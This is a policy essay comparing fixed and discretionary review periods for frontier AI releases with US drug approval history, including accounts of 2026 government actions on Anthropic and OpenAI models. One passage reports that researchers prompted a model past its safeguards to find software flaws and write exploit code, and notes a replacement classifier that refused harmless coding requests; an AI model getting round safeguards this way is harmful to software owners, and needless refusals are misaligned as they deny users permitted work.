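# Fixed Review Periods and Discretionary Fast-Tracking for Frontier AI Releases: What Drug Approval Shows

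## How a release review is timed, and why drug approval is the comparison

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Before a developer releases one, a government may want to examine it, for instance to learn how well it can break into computer systems. The government can set a fixed review period in advance for every model in a class, or it can use discretionary review, in which officials speed up, extend or halt each case as they judge best.

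Drug regulators have faced this choice for decades. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared AI models to drugs when he spoke of releasing them "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. *Certified Safe* (2024) had already urged governments to consider approval regulation for frontier AI. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, falls well short of approval regulation. It is voluntary for developers, and its review window is 30 days, down from 90 in a draft, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026).

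How long a review should last is a separate question from whether AI needs an agency like the FDA. A licensing agency can review releases quickly or slowly, and a voluntary scheme needs a closing date as much as a compulsory one does.

### What a timing rule has to settle

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and a statute gives the government 30 days to examine it. The statute still leaves most of the outcome open.

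The 30 days could begin when the developer gives notice, when examiners have working access to the model, or when examiners confirm that they have everything they need. If the period begins on notice, a developer can use it up by being slow to provide access. If it begins on confirmation, examiners can delay the start for as long as they like by not confirming.

A review can also be interrupted. For example, the developer might retrain the model in the third week to fix a flaw that the examiners found, and some of the finished tests may no longer apply. The rule might let the clock keep running, pause it while the developer works, add a set number of days, or restart it. If officials may extend the review whenever they see a reason, however many times, the 30 days are little more than an estimate, and the review is discretionary even if the statute sets a fixed period.

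Finally, the expiry rule determines what happens if the 30 days run out without a decision. The developer may be free to release the model, or it may have to keep waiting, possibly with the missed deadline counted against the agency's record. Two countries could therefore both advertise a 30-day review and have nearly opposite rules. Officials who want more time have to refuse the release if it would otherwise go ahead by default, but they can do nothing if the prohibition continues until they decide.

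Political scientists use "deadline" more strictly than most people do. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) defines it as a target time plus a penalty the agency bears for missing it. By that definition, many published review periods are not deadlines, because no one in government is penalized for missing them.

### Three things people mean by fast-tracking

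Carpenter and colleagues use the term "agency time discretion" for an agency's leeway over when to decide, whatever it decides. *Deadlines In Administrative Law*, an article on how Congress, presidents and courts control agencies, describes the timing of agency action as a basic means of control that legal scholars had largely overlooked. Officials can also have discretion over things other than timing, and discussions of "fast-tracking" often conflate several kinds.

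When an agency tells a developer that it will fast-track a model, it may mean one of three things. It may finish the review in 10 days instead of the usual 30, which is discretion over how long to review. It may review the model before two rivals' models that are waiting for the same examiners, which is discretion over who gets the quick route. Or it may skip a planned study of how people misuse the model and rely on reports after release, which is discretion over how much evidence is enough. This third kind can shorten the wait even if the examiners work no faster. The FDA uses it when it approves a cancer drug because tumours shrink, before anyone knows whether patients live longer.

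Each way of speeding up a review has a different drawback. A hurried examination may miss problems that a slower one would catch. Moving one developer up the queue delays its competitors. Accepting less evidence shifts risk onto people who use the product while the missing studies are under way.

A rule that removes one of these freedoms leaves the others in place. An agency with a strict 30-day limit can still choose which developers get a 10-day review and what evidence to accept. A strict limit may even put more pressure on the evidence standard, because an official who has an open question and no time left must either refuse the product or accept less evidence.

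### Two ways to be wrong

An agency that reviews releases can approve a product that turns out to be harmful, or it can delay a good one. Delaying a good drug harms patients who would have lived longer or suffered less. A delayed AI model might harm a hospital that could have used it to find security flaws in its own software before an attacker did.

A harmful release is easier to see than a harmful delay. It has a product name, an approval date and victims whose injuries doctors, journalists and courts can trace to it. Patients who die while an application waits for review usually don't know the application exists, and their death certificates list the disease as the cause. An official who fears blame therefore has a reason to take longer than the balance of harms would justify. Critics of the FDA made roughly this charge from the 1970s to the 1990s. According to Carpenter and colleagues,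 they complained that the agency was slow to approve drugs it was going to approve anyway.

Once a review has a deadline, anyone in Congress can count the late decisions without knowing who suffered from them. Carpenter and colleagues argue that this can reverse an agency's incentives, because a missed deadline is visible immediately and a funding cut can follow quickly, while the damage from a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear, if it appears at all. A harmful approval may still be the more conspicuous error over ten years, but a late decision is more conspicuous to a manager with a target to meet by September.

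### The FDA's procedure and the bargain of 1992

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States submits a new drug application to the FDA, which contains results from human trials and data on the drug's chemistry, manufacture and pharmacology. Biological products have a parallel application. If the FDA approves the application, the company may sell the product.

FDA staff assign each application to standard or priority review. Priority review is for drugs where "no satisfactory alternative therapy exists", or which would significantly improve on what is already on the market. It moves the target date months earlier, so a timetable that looks fixed depends partly on a discretionary choice made at the start.

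Dangers that the trials missed can emerge after approval. The FDA may then issue a safety alert or add a boxed warning, the most serious warning a US drug label can carry. In the worst cases, the drug comes off the market.

According to Carpenter and colleagues, the FDA reviewed new drugs without time constraints in the two decades before 1992. That year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), under which drug companies would pay fees to fund more reviewers and the FDA would commit to deciding a set share of applications on time. The share rose in steps to 90% over the first five years, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Performance Reports*. The deadline was 12 months for a standard application and 6 months for a priority one. When Congress renewed the Act in 1997, the priority goal stayed at 6 months and the standard goal fell to 10 months, with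 the 90% level due by 2002.

The FDA faces only an indirect penalty for missing its review goals. No statute obliges it to meet them, but Congress has to renew its power to collect fees every five years and has tied renewal to performance, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* explained in 2008. Janet Woodcock, then the agency's head of drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said that the FDA would not approve a drug before it was ready. Carpenter and colleagues treat them as much more binding, because tens of millions of dollars for staff depended on them. Both descriptions are partly right, since the FDA can miss any one date without penalty but would put its funding at risk by missing many. The fee for an application with clinical data rose from about $257,000 in 1998, by the Cato Institute's figures, to $4.3 million in fiscal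 year 2025, when user fees of all kinds supplied about half of the FDA's budget, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

Reviews did get faster. GAO's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002), by the audit office of Congress, found that the fees had paid for more reviewers and that new drugs reached Americans sooner as a result. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) put the time at more than 29 months in 1992 and, today, 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones, and credited PDUFA with the whole change. This overstates PDUFA's effect, because the 1992 figure is an average, which a few very slow cases can pull up, while the current figures are medians. Approval times were also gradually falling before the Act.

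### The goals now in force

The current goals, which cover fiscal years 2023 to 2027, use the same numbers as those after 1997: the FDA is to act on 90% of priority applications within 6 months and 90% of standard ones within 10. But the clock now starts later for some drugs. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 explains that the agency takes up to 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. For new biological products and new molecular entities (drugs whose active ingredient the FDA has not approved before), the clock starts only after those 60 days. For all other applications, it starts on receipt. A company with a new molecular entity therefore waits about 12 months for a "10-month" decision and about 8 months for a "6-month" one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce gives the same two figures as median approval times.

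The goal is to "act" on an application, which can mean approving it or sending a complete response letter that lists what still stands in the way of approval. The FDA can therefore meet its deadline without approving the drug. By the agency's preliminary count, 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard applications from fiscal year 2024 were approved in the first round. A company that resubmits after a complete response letter starts a new review clock of 2 or 6 months, depending on the class of resubmission. Release can therefore take much longer than the time PDUFA fixes for an answer.

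The FDA met most of its review deadlines for fiscal year 2024, acting on time on 38 of 40 priority applications for new molecular entities and biological products and on 27 of 29 standard ones.

The FDA's authority to collect fees expires at the end of September 2027. The agency and the industry that pays the fees negotiate the goals for the next five years, and Congress settles the final language, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The FDA published the proposed agreement, PDUFA VIII, on 14 August 2026. It keeps the existing review timelines, according to *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026), a summary from BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association. The main change to review timing is that the FDA could push the goal date back by three months, once only, if an inspection before approval finds deficiencies at the plant and the company meets the agency to discuss its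 repairs. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) calls this extension discretionary. This is probably one of the most settled review timetables any regulator has, yet the parties are still adjusting what can delay a decision. The draft also commissions an outside study of why reviews miss their dates or need extensions.

Congress has yet to pass the renewal. After the November 2026 midterm elections, an FDA official said the results were unlikely to affect it (RAPS, *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*). The bill may also draw other disputes. In January, Holland & Knight (2026) expected argument over the FDA's expedited programmes, including the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a pilot the agency announced in 2025. Those disputes concern who gets faster review, and they can continue without changing the 6-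 and 10-month review periods.

### Why drugs

Deadlines are common in government. A 1988 law, for example, gave the US Environmental Protection Agency ten years to re-register 700 pesticide substances. But researchers can much less often check, product by product, whether decisions made under a deadline were good ones. Carpenter and colleagues could do this for drugs because there are records of both review times and what happened after approval. They assembled data on how many months the FDA took to review each of 1,034 new molecular entities it approved between 1950 and 2008. For drugs approved after the review deadlines were introduced, they could also look up new boxed warnings, withdrawals for safety reasons, safety alerts, and discontinued dosage forms.

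The deadline for reviewing standard drugs also changed while the agency and its basic task stayed the same. At first there was no deadline, then it was 12 months, then 10. If a deadline affects when officials decide, the cluster of decisions around month 12 should move to month 10 when the deadline does. This is a sharper test than comparing one agency with another, but the evidence is still observational because nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random. Fees, staff numbers and medicine itself were also changing in the same years.

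No AI regulator has a record like this, which is why it makes sense to start with drugs, even though a drug is a fixed compound and a model's behaviour can change with later training and use. However, the drug data cover harmful approvals far better than harmful delays. The FDA eventually approved all 1,034 drugs, and no register lists the patients who got worse while an application waited.

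## How governments reviewed frontier models before release in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. By the end of that month the US government had held up new models from two American companies, and the order's 30-day limit applied to neither delay. Officials did not finish the framework meant to implement the limit until August, and had still not published it by mid-October.

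### What the order provides

The order was largely a reaction to Mythos, a model that the AI developer Anthropic announced in April. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners under a scheme called Project Glasswing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, dates the start of the process that led to the order to that announcement.

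Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which deals with release, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to produce a voluntary framework and a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is above the threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model". Because only cyber capability counts, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition.

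A developer therefore can't look up whether the order covers its model. Officials share their assessments "as appropriate". Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test would tell attackers and developers what the government looks for. But in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI governance consultant De Mooy (2026) pointed out that export-control rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as bit lengths for encryption, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict before a training run ends whether their model will face review.

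Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner is due to receive it. Trusted partners are organisations that get a model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose them.

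The government's access period of up to 30 days ends when trusted partners get the model, although the law firm King & Spalding, like many others, summarised it as ending at public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does. Under the order, the government could examine a model for 30 days and selected partners could then have it to themselves for three months.

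Trump was due to sign an earlier version in May but postponed it hours before the announcement. CyberScoop reported that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried about competition with China. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, based on a leaked copy, described government access up to 90 days before "wider release". If that paraphrase is exact, the draft and the signed order measure the access period from different events, so the change was not simply a cut from 90 days to 30. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) linked the delay to industry concerns about overregulation.

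Under the disclaimer in section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies can still use their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also gives no one a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer whose review ran past 30 days could not sue under it. A week after the signing, Heath (2026) argued in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order rested on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Four days later, the Commerce Department used one of its powers under other laws.

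### Nineteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described weeks of testing before launch in which the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations tried to defeat Fable 5's safeguards.

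At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, with immediate effect, to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals abroad, in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

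The requirement applied "until further notice", under threat of criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report on the letter carried by News Times (2026).

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Reuters saw a copy in which officials expressed fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported. Both accounts can be true if the letter named a danger without giving evidence.

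The evidence seems to have come from Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the reported technique gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic was testing its own product and had a strong interest in getting the controls lifted, and Commerce published no evidence of its own that would let outsiders judge.

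The legal basis was also new. Commerce can tell a company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs an export licence for particular transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, but never this broadly. The Anthropic letter treated remote use of a model as an export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, cited three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department had taken the opposite view of remote access to cloud software. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, partly on the ground that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary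 in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that the law required none.

Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's engagement had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 to the entities on an attached list, which numbered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Selected users therefore regained access to the model with fewer safeguards before the heavily safeguarded public version returned.

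On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls altogether, and access returned the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 had been unavailable for 19. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and outputs. By the company's figures, it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also refused harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and, Anthropic wrote, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment applied to the old safeguards too, it is hard to see why the new classifier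 was needed. Fox Business said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to future models that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to assign its own technical staff to work with the evaluators. It did not specify how many days of early access they would get. In its June statement, the company had supported letting the government block unsafe deployments under a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process, but complained that the directive did not follow such a process.

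### GPT-5.6 and the limited preview

OpenAI said in the week of the signing that it would comply with the order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). On 26 June, the day of Commerce's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) attributed the restriction to a government request. The company agreed because it thought this was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks, but it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, citing The Information, reported that chief executive Sam Altman told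 staff the administration would approve preview customers case by case. TechSpot could not establish what made a customer eligible.

OpenAI assessed that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, did not reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in the company's safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. It is unknown whether the model would have counted as a covered frontier model, because the government's benchmark was not due until August.

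CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official denied that the administration had given a green light, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

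Both delays were shorter than the 30 days in the order. But a hospital or bank that depended on Fable 5 could not have known on 13 June whether it would be without the model for a week or a year. A developer planning a launch had the same problem. Both cases happened before the framework existed, so they are evidence of how officials behave without one, and we can learn little from them about how well reviews under the framework have worked.

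### A framework finished and kept secret

In mid-July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had begun deciding which companies and other organizations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. The White House again denied that it approved releases.

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later the White House announced that the framework was complete, but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials met companies on 4 August to go through the framework. Three sources told Axios that officials had no plans to publish it and would give the details only to companies taking part (*White House plans to keep AI framework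 under wraps*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement.

The Next Web reported that the benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the framework itself is not. The White House could therefore publish the procedural rules, including any time limits, without revealing how the NSA tests a model. By withholding them, it also favours the companies that have read them, as Stan (2026) objected in September in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

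In August, Protect Democracy, a campaign group, asked for the framework's text, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies. On 1 September it sued four federal offices to enforce the request (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A coalition from the left and right also called for publication. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) listed unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

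De Mooy has asked for yearly unclassified figures on the models reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. Without such figures or the framework itself, outsiders judging the autumn's releases depend on what companies and unnamed officials choose to disclose, and can't tell whether a given model had 30 days of government testing, five or none. De Mooy also noted reports that in June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

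### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has in effect built a licensing regime, because it sets the standards a model must meet and decides who gets early access and when the public can use it. The think tank considers the scheme voluntary in name only, since OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after watching the government take Anthropic's models off the market, and every later developer knows the same could happen to it. It also suspects a motive other than security, because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and had designated the company a supply-chain risk. But it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

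The administration official who denied giving OpenAI permission cited the order's disclaimer and described government testing and meetings as voluntary. In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, the White House denied that the government was overseeing AI models at all and said that doing so would be overreach that would chill free speech and innovation.

The critics are right about Fable 5 for the 18 days in which Commerce required a licence. A letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) described the action as a licence requirement on the public distribution of a model. The disclaimer in section 3 doesn't answer the critics, because it has no bearing on Commerce's action under export law. Lutnick's use of the word "approve" doesn't help the administration's case either.

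The case of GPT-5.6 is less clear. No agency ordered OpenAI to do anything, and the company said it agreed to the government's request because it expected to reach general release sooner. It could have given that reason whether it feared a Commerce letter or was simply cooperating. Still, I would not expect many developers to test whether they could refuse a request from a government that has just shut down a competitor's product.

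### Waiting periods elsewhere

None of the main laws outside Washington sets a fixed period during which a finished frontier model must wait for a government's examination.

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with heavier ones for models that it presumes to carry systemic risk. That presumption starts at 10²⁵ operations of training compute. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer does not have to wait for the Commission's answer before release, but the Commission can later ask it to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers began on 2 August 2026.

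China comes closer to approval before release. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a public service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration. In practice, companies register such a service before they launch it. Separate rules on algorithm filings give officials 30 working days once the paperwork is complete, but they let a company file after its service has begun. The 2023 measures set no time limit for the security assessment, so registration before launch has no fixed review period. Registration applies only to public services, so a company can finish a model and use it internally without registering.

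California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing serious risks, release a transparency report no later than the model itself, and report critical safety incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies ways to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These duties have deadlines, but a developer that meets them can release a model whenever it chooses.

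### Bills in Congress

A statute could set the length of a federal review, and several proposals touch on the subject. The most developed is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which a bipartisan group circulated as a discussion draft in early June. It would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, and would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to De Mooy and the law firm Pillsbury. The business site Enterprise DNA reported in August that the bill had stalled in the House over the override and was unlikely to advance in the current Congress, though the site is a weak source for a legislative forecast.

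The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act are newer. After Congress received both bills, the Center for American Progress called them early attempts to deal with the summer's problems. The center's own proposal would let the executive branch temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The center did not propose how many days a restriction could last.

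In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that Congress consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release. It warned that the order could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks.

### The missing parts of the American clock

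The order includes a number but leaves most other parts of a timing rule unspecified. The published text and the two cases compare as follows.

| Part of the rule | Executive Order 14409 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None named; the period counts back from the planned release to trusted partners | Commerce's letter, three days after release | Government request before the launch |
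| Length | Up to 30 days | "Until further notice"; 18 days in the event | None announced; 13 days of limited preview |
| Extension | Not mentioned | No limit | No limit |
| End | No stated consequence | Commerce withdrew the controls | OpenAI launched after government testing |

The order defines the review period oddly, by counting back from a planned release. If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 31 March and gives the government access on 21 March, the government has ten days, and nothing in the order entitles it to the full 30. If the developer postpones the release, the government may gain time or may already have used up its 30 days, depending on whether "up to 30 days" limits the total period of access or only how early access can begin.

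Before access begins, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, but the order sets no deadline for the NSA director to reply. A slow reply could delay a careful developer longer than the review itself, while a developer that never asked would avoid that delay.

The order also doesn't cover changes to the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier while its case was open, and CAISI had to test the safeguards again. The order doesn't cover faults discovered after release either, and the Fable 5 case began with one. A review period that ends on time gives a developer little certainty if another department can reopen the matter three days later under a different law.

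Nor does any official bear a penalty for lateness, so the 30 days are not a deadline in Carpenter and colleagues' sense.

The secret framework may fill some of these gaps in ways known only to the participating companies and the government. On the text alone, a developer may release its model once the 30 days have expired, because it never needed permission. De Mooy wants to make that explicit by setting a maximum period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invokes a defined legal power and states its reasons.

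## What happens when a review period runs out

US drug law has set a 180-day limit on reviews twice, with opposite results when officials missed it. Under a 1938 Act, officials could hold back a new drug until the 180th day after the company filed its application. If they had not formally refused it by then, the company could start selling. Under amendments that Congress passed in 1962, officials had 180 days to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing, and if they did neither, the drug stayed off the market.

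### The sixty-day rule and thalidomide

The 180 days in the 1938 Act applied only if officials extended the review. Under the text reproduced by the Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund (2018), an application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless officials had written to the company to postpone that date. To refuse a drug, officials had to give the company notice and a chance for a hearing, then issue an order before the application took effect.

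Before an application took effect, officials could refuse it simply because they had too little information to tell whether the drug was safe. Afterward, they could suspend the drug only after another notice and hearing, and only if new experience or tests showed it to be unsafe or the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. Letting the sixtieth day pass therefore shifted the burden of proof from the company to the FDA.

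Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. About a month later, her supervisors gave her an application for thalidomide, a sedative already sold widely in Europe, because it looked easy. In autobiographical reflections published by the FDA, Kelsey recalled that a drug was approved automatically when the review deadline passed, even if the staff had forgotten the deadline. Reviewers got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day, but Kelsey understood that an application had once been approved that way anyway. Only about a dozen medical officers reviewed new drugs at the time, and some of them worked half-time.

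Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, found gaps in the application. The evidence from patients consisted of about thirty doctors' reports, many closer to testimonials than to studies. The Act required less than proof of danger to deny an application, contrary to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, but a formal refusal could lead to a hearing. Barbara Moulton, a former FDA officer, told Kelsey that she could declare the application incomplete instead of approving or refusing it. On 10 November 1960, as the 60 days ran out, Kelsey did so in a letter to the American distributor, Merrell, that listed what was missing. The letter started a new 60-day period. Kelsey kept asking for more evidence, and the period restarted several times, as FDA historian John Swann told WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024).

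The restarts gave Kelsey far more time than the Act's extension would have. An extension to 180 days would have run out around March 1961. By then Kelsey had read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose long-term thalidomide patients had developed nerve damage. The letter led her to ask whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. But the FDA did not hear that thalidomide might cause birth defects until 30 November 1961. Merrell withdrew its application the following March, about 18 months after filing it. The FDA could still have refused the drug within 180 days, but it would have had to defend the refusal with reports of nerve damage and an unanswered question about pregnancy.

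Merrell's representative phoned repeatedly, complained to Kelsey's superiors and asked for a different reviewer. The company wanted the drug on sale by Christmas, which it considered the season for sedatives. A less stubborn reviewer might have given in. Reviewers could delay approval almost at their discretion by continuing to send letters declaring an application incomplete, but if they lost track of the 60-day limit, the drug was approved automatically. Custom restrained them somewhat, since they had to be specific about the faults and considered it unsporting to sit on an application and then declare it incomplete at the last moment.

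Thalidomide is a strong argument against release by default, but it is only one case, and Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she delayed the drug's approval. She later described the FDA's objections as theoretical, based on the lack of evidence that the drug was safe, so the same letters would have kept a harmless sedative off the market for just as long.

### After 1962, silence no longer approved a drug

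The U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* ended the rule that a drug application took effect automatically when the review period ran out. Section 104 barred the sale of any new drug without an approval. Officials had 180 days, or longer if the company agreed, to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing. If the company accepted, further time limits applied to the hearing and the final order. The section specified no consequence if officials missed the 180-day deadline. Congress also let the head of the department suspend an approval immediately if a drug posed an "imminent hazard" and hold the hearing afterward, which made mistakes easier to reverse.

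Approval still works this way, so a missed PDUFA goal does not put a drug on the market. More generally, an agency that misses a deadline usually keeps its power to act. In *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, Wu quotes the Supreme Court describing a kind of deadline that "seeks speed" but still lets an official act late. A company may be able to sue over a long delay, but the most it can expect is an order requiring the agency to decide.

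Agencies can run very late when nothing happens on the day a deadline expires and they face no other pressure. Wu cites a finding that federal agencies completed regulations an average of 386 days after the deadline. Writing regulations is a different job from reviewing products, though. The FDA meets most of its goals, but its fee income depends on its punctuality.

A reviewer with unfinished work on day 180 can keep working and no longer needs an "incomplete" letter to stop a release. The FDA still uses something similar at the start of a review, when it refuses to file an application that lacks essential material, so the company at least learns early that its review period is not running. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* reports such refusals for 73 of 1,180 new drug applications (6.2%).

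### Thirty days before a human trial

Although the FDA kept thalidomide off the market, American patients still received it because Merrell had given it to more than 1,000 doctors as an experimental drug. The company told some of them that they need not bother much with records. Kelsey recalled that the FDA linked those supplies to ten cases of phocomelia, a condition in which babies are born with missing or shortened limbs. The 1962 amendments let the FDA require companies to submit animal tests and other early safety work before giving a new drug to people.

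Companies now file an application before a first human trial, and the FDA handles these applications with release by default. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or earlier if the agency allows it, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold.

A reviewer who has doubts on day 29 can impose the hold by telephone. The FDA must give a brief reason at the time and a written explanation within 30 days. When the agency wrote these rules in 1987, one commenter wanted companies to get 48 hours' notice of a hold imposed for safety reasons, and another wanted most other holds to wait until the company had exhausted its appeals. The FDA rejected both requests, arguing in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that the procedure had to be informal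 because reviewers had so little time before a trial could start. When a release goes ahead by default after a short review period, officials need a quick way to stop it.

If the FDA's initial 30-day review period runs out without a hold, the company can start the trial. Once a hold is in place, the company can answer the FDA's objections, and the FDA then has 30 days to reply. If it replies late, the trial still can't start, because the current rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, forbid it until the FDA lifts the hold.

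Holds are common for at least one class of drugs. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* covers 739 applications to test plant-based drugs. About a quarter were initially put on hold or withdrawn. The FDA initially cleared 69% of the cancer applications and 58% of the others. These proportions may differ for ordinary drugs, but they suggest that a regulator can intervene often even when release is the default.

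Release by default is also less dangerous here than it was in 1960, because a drug with a problem the reviewer missed goes into a first trial rather than straight to millions of patients. That trial usually involves a small number of people under medical supervision, and the FDA can halt it after it has begun.

### Mergers: a short wait that officials can shorten or extend

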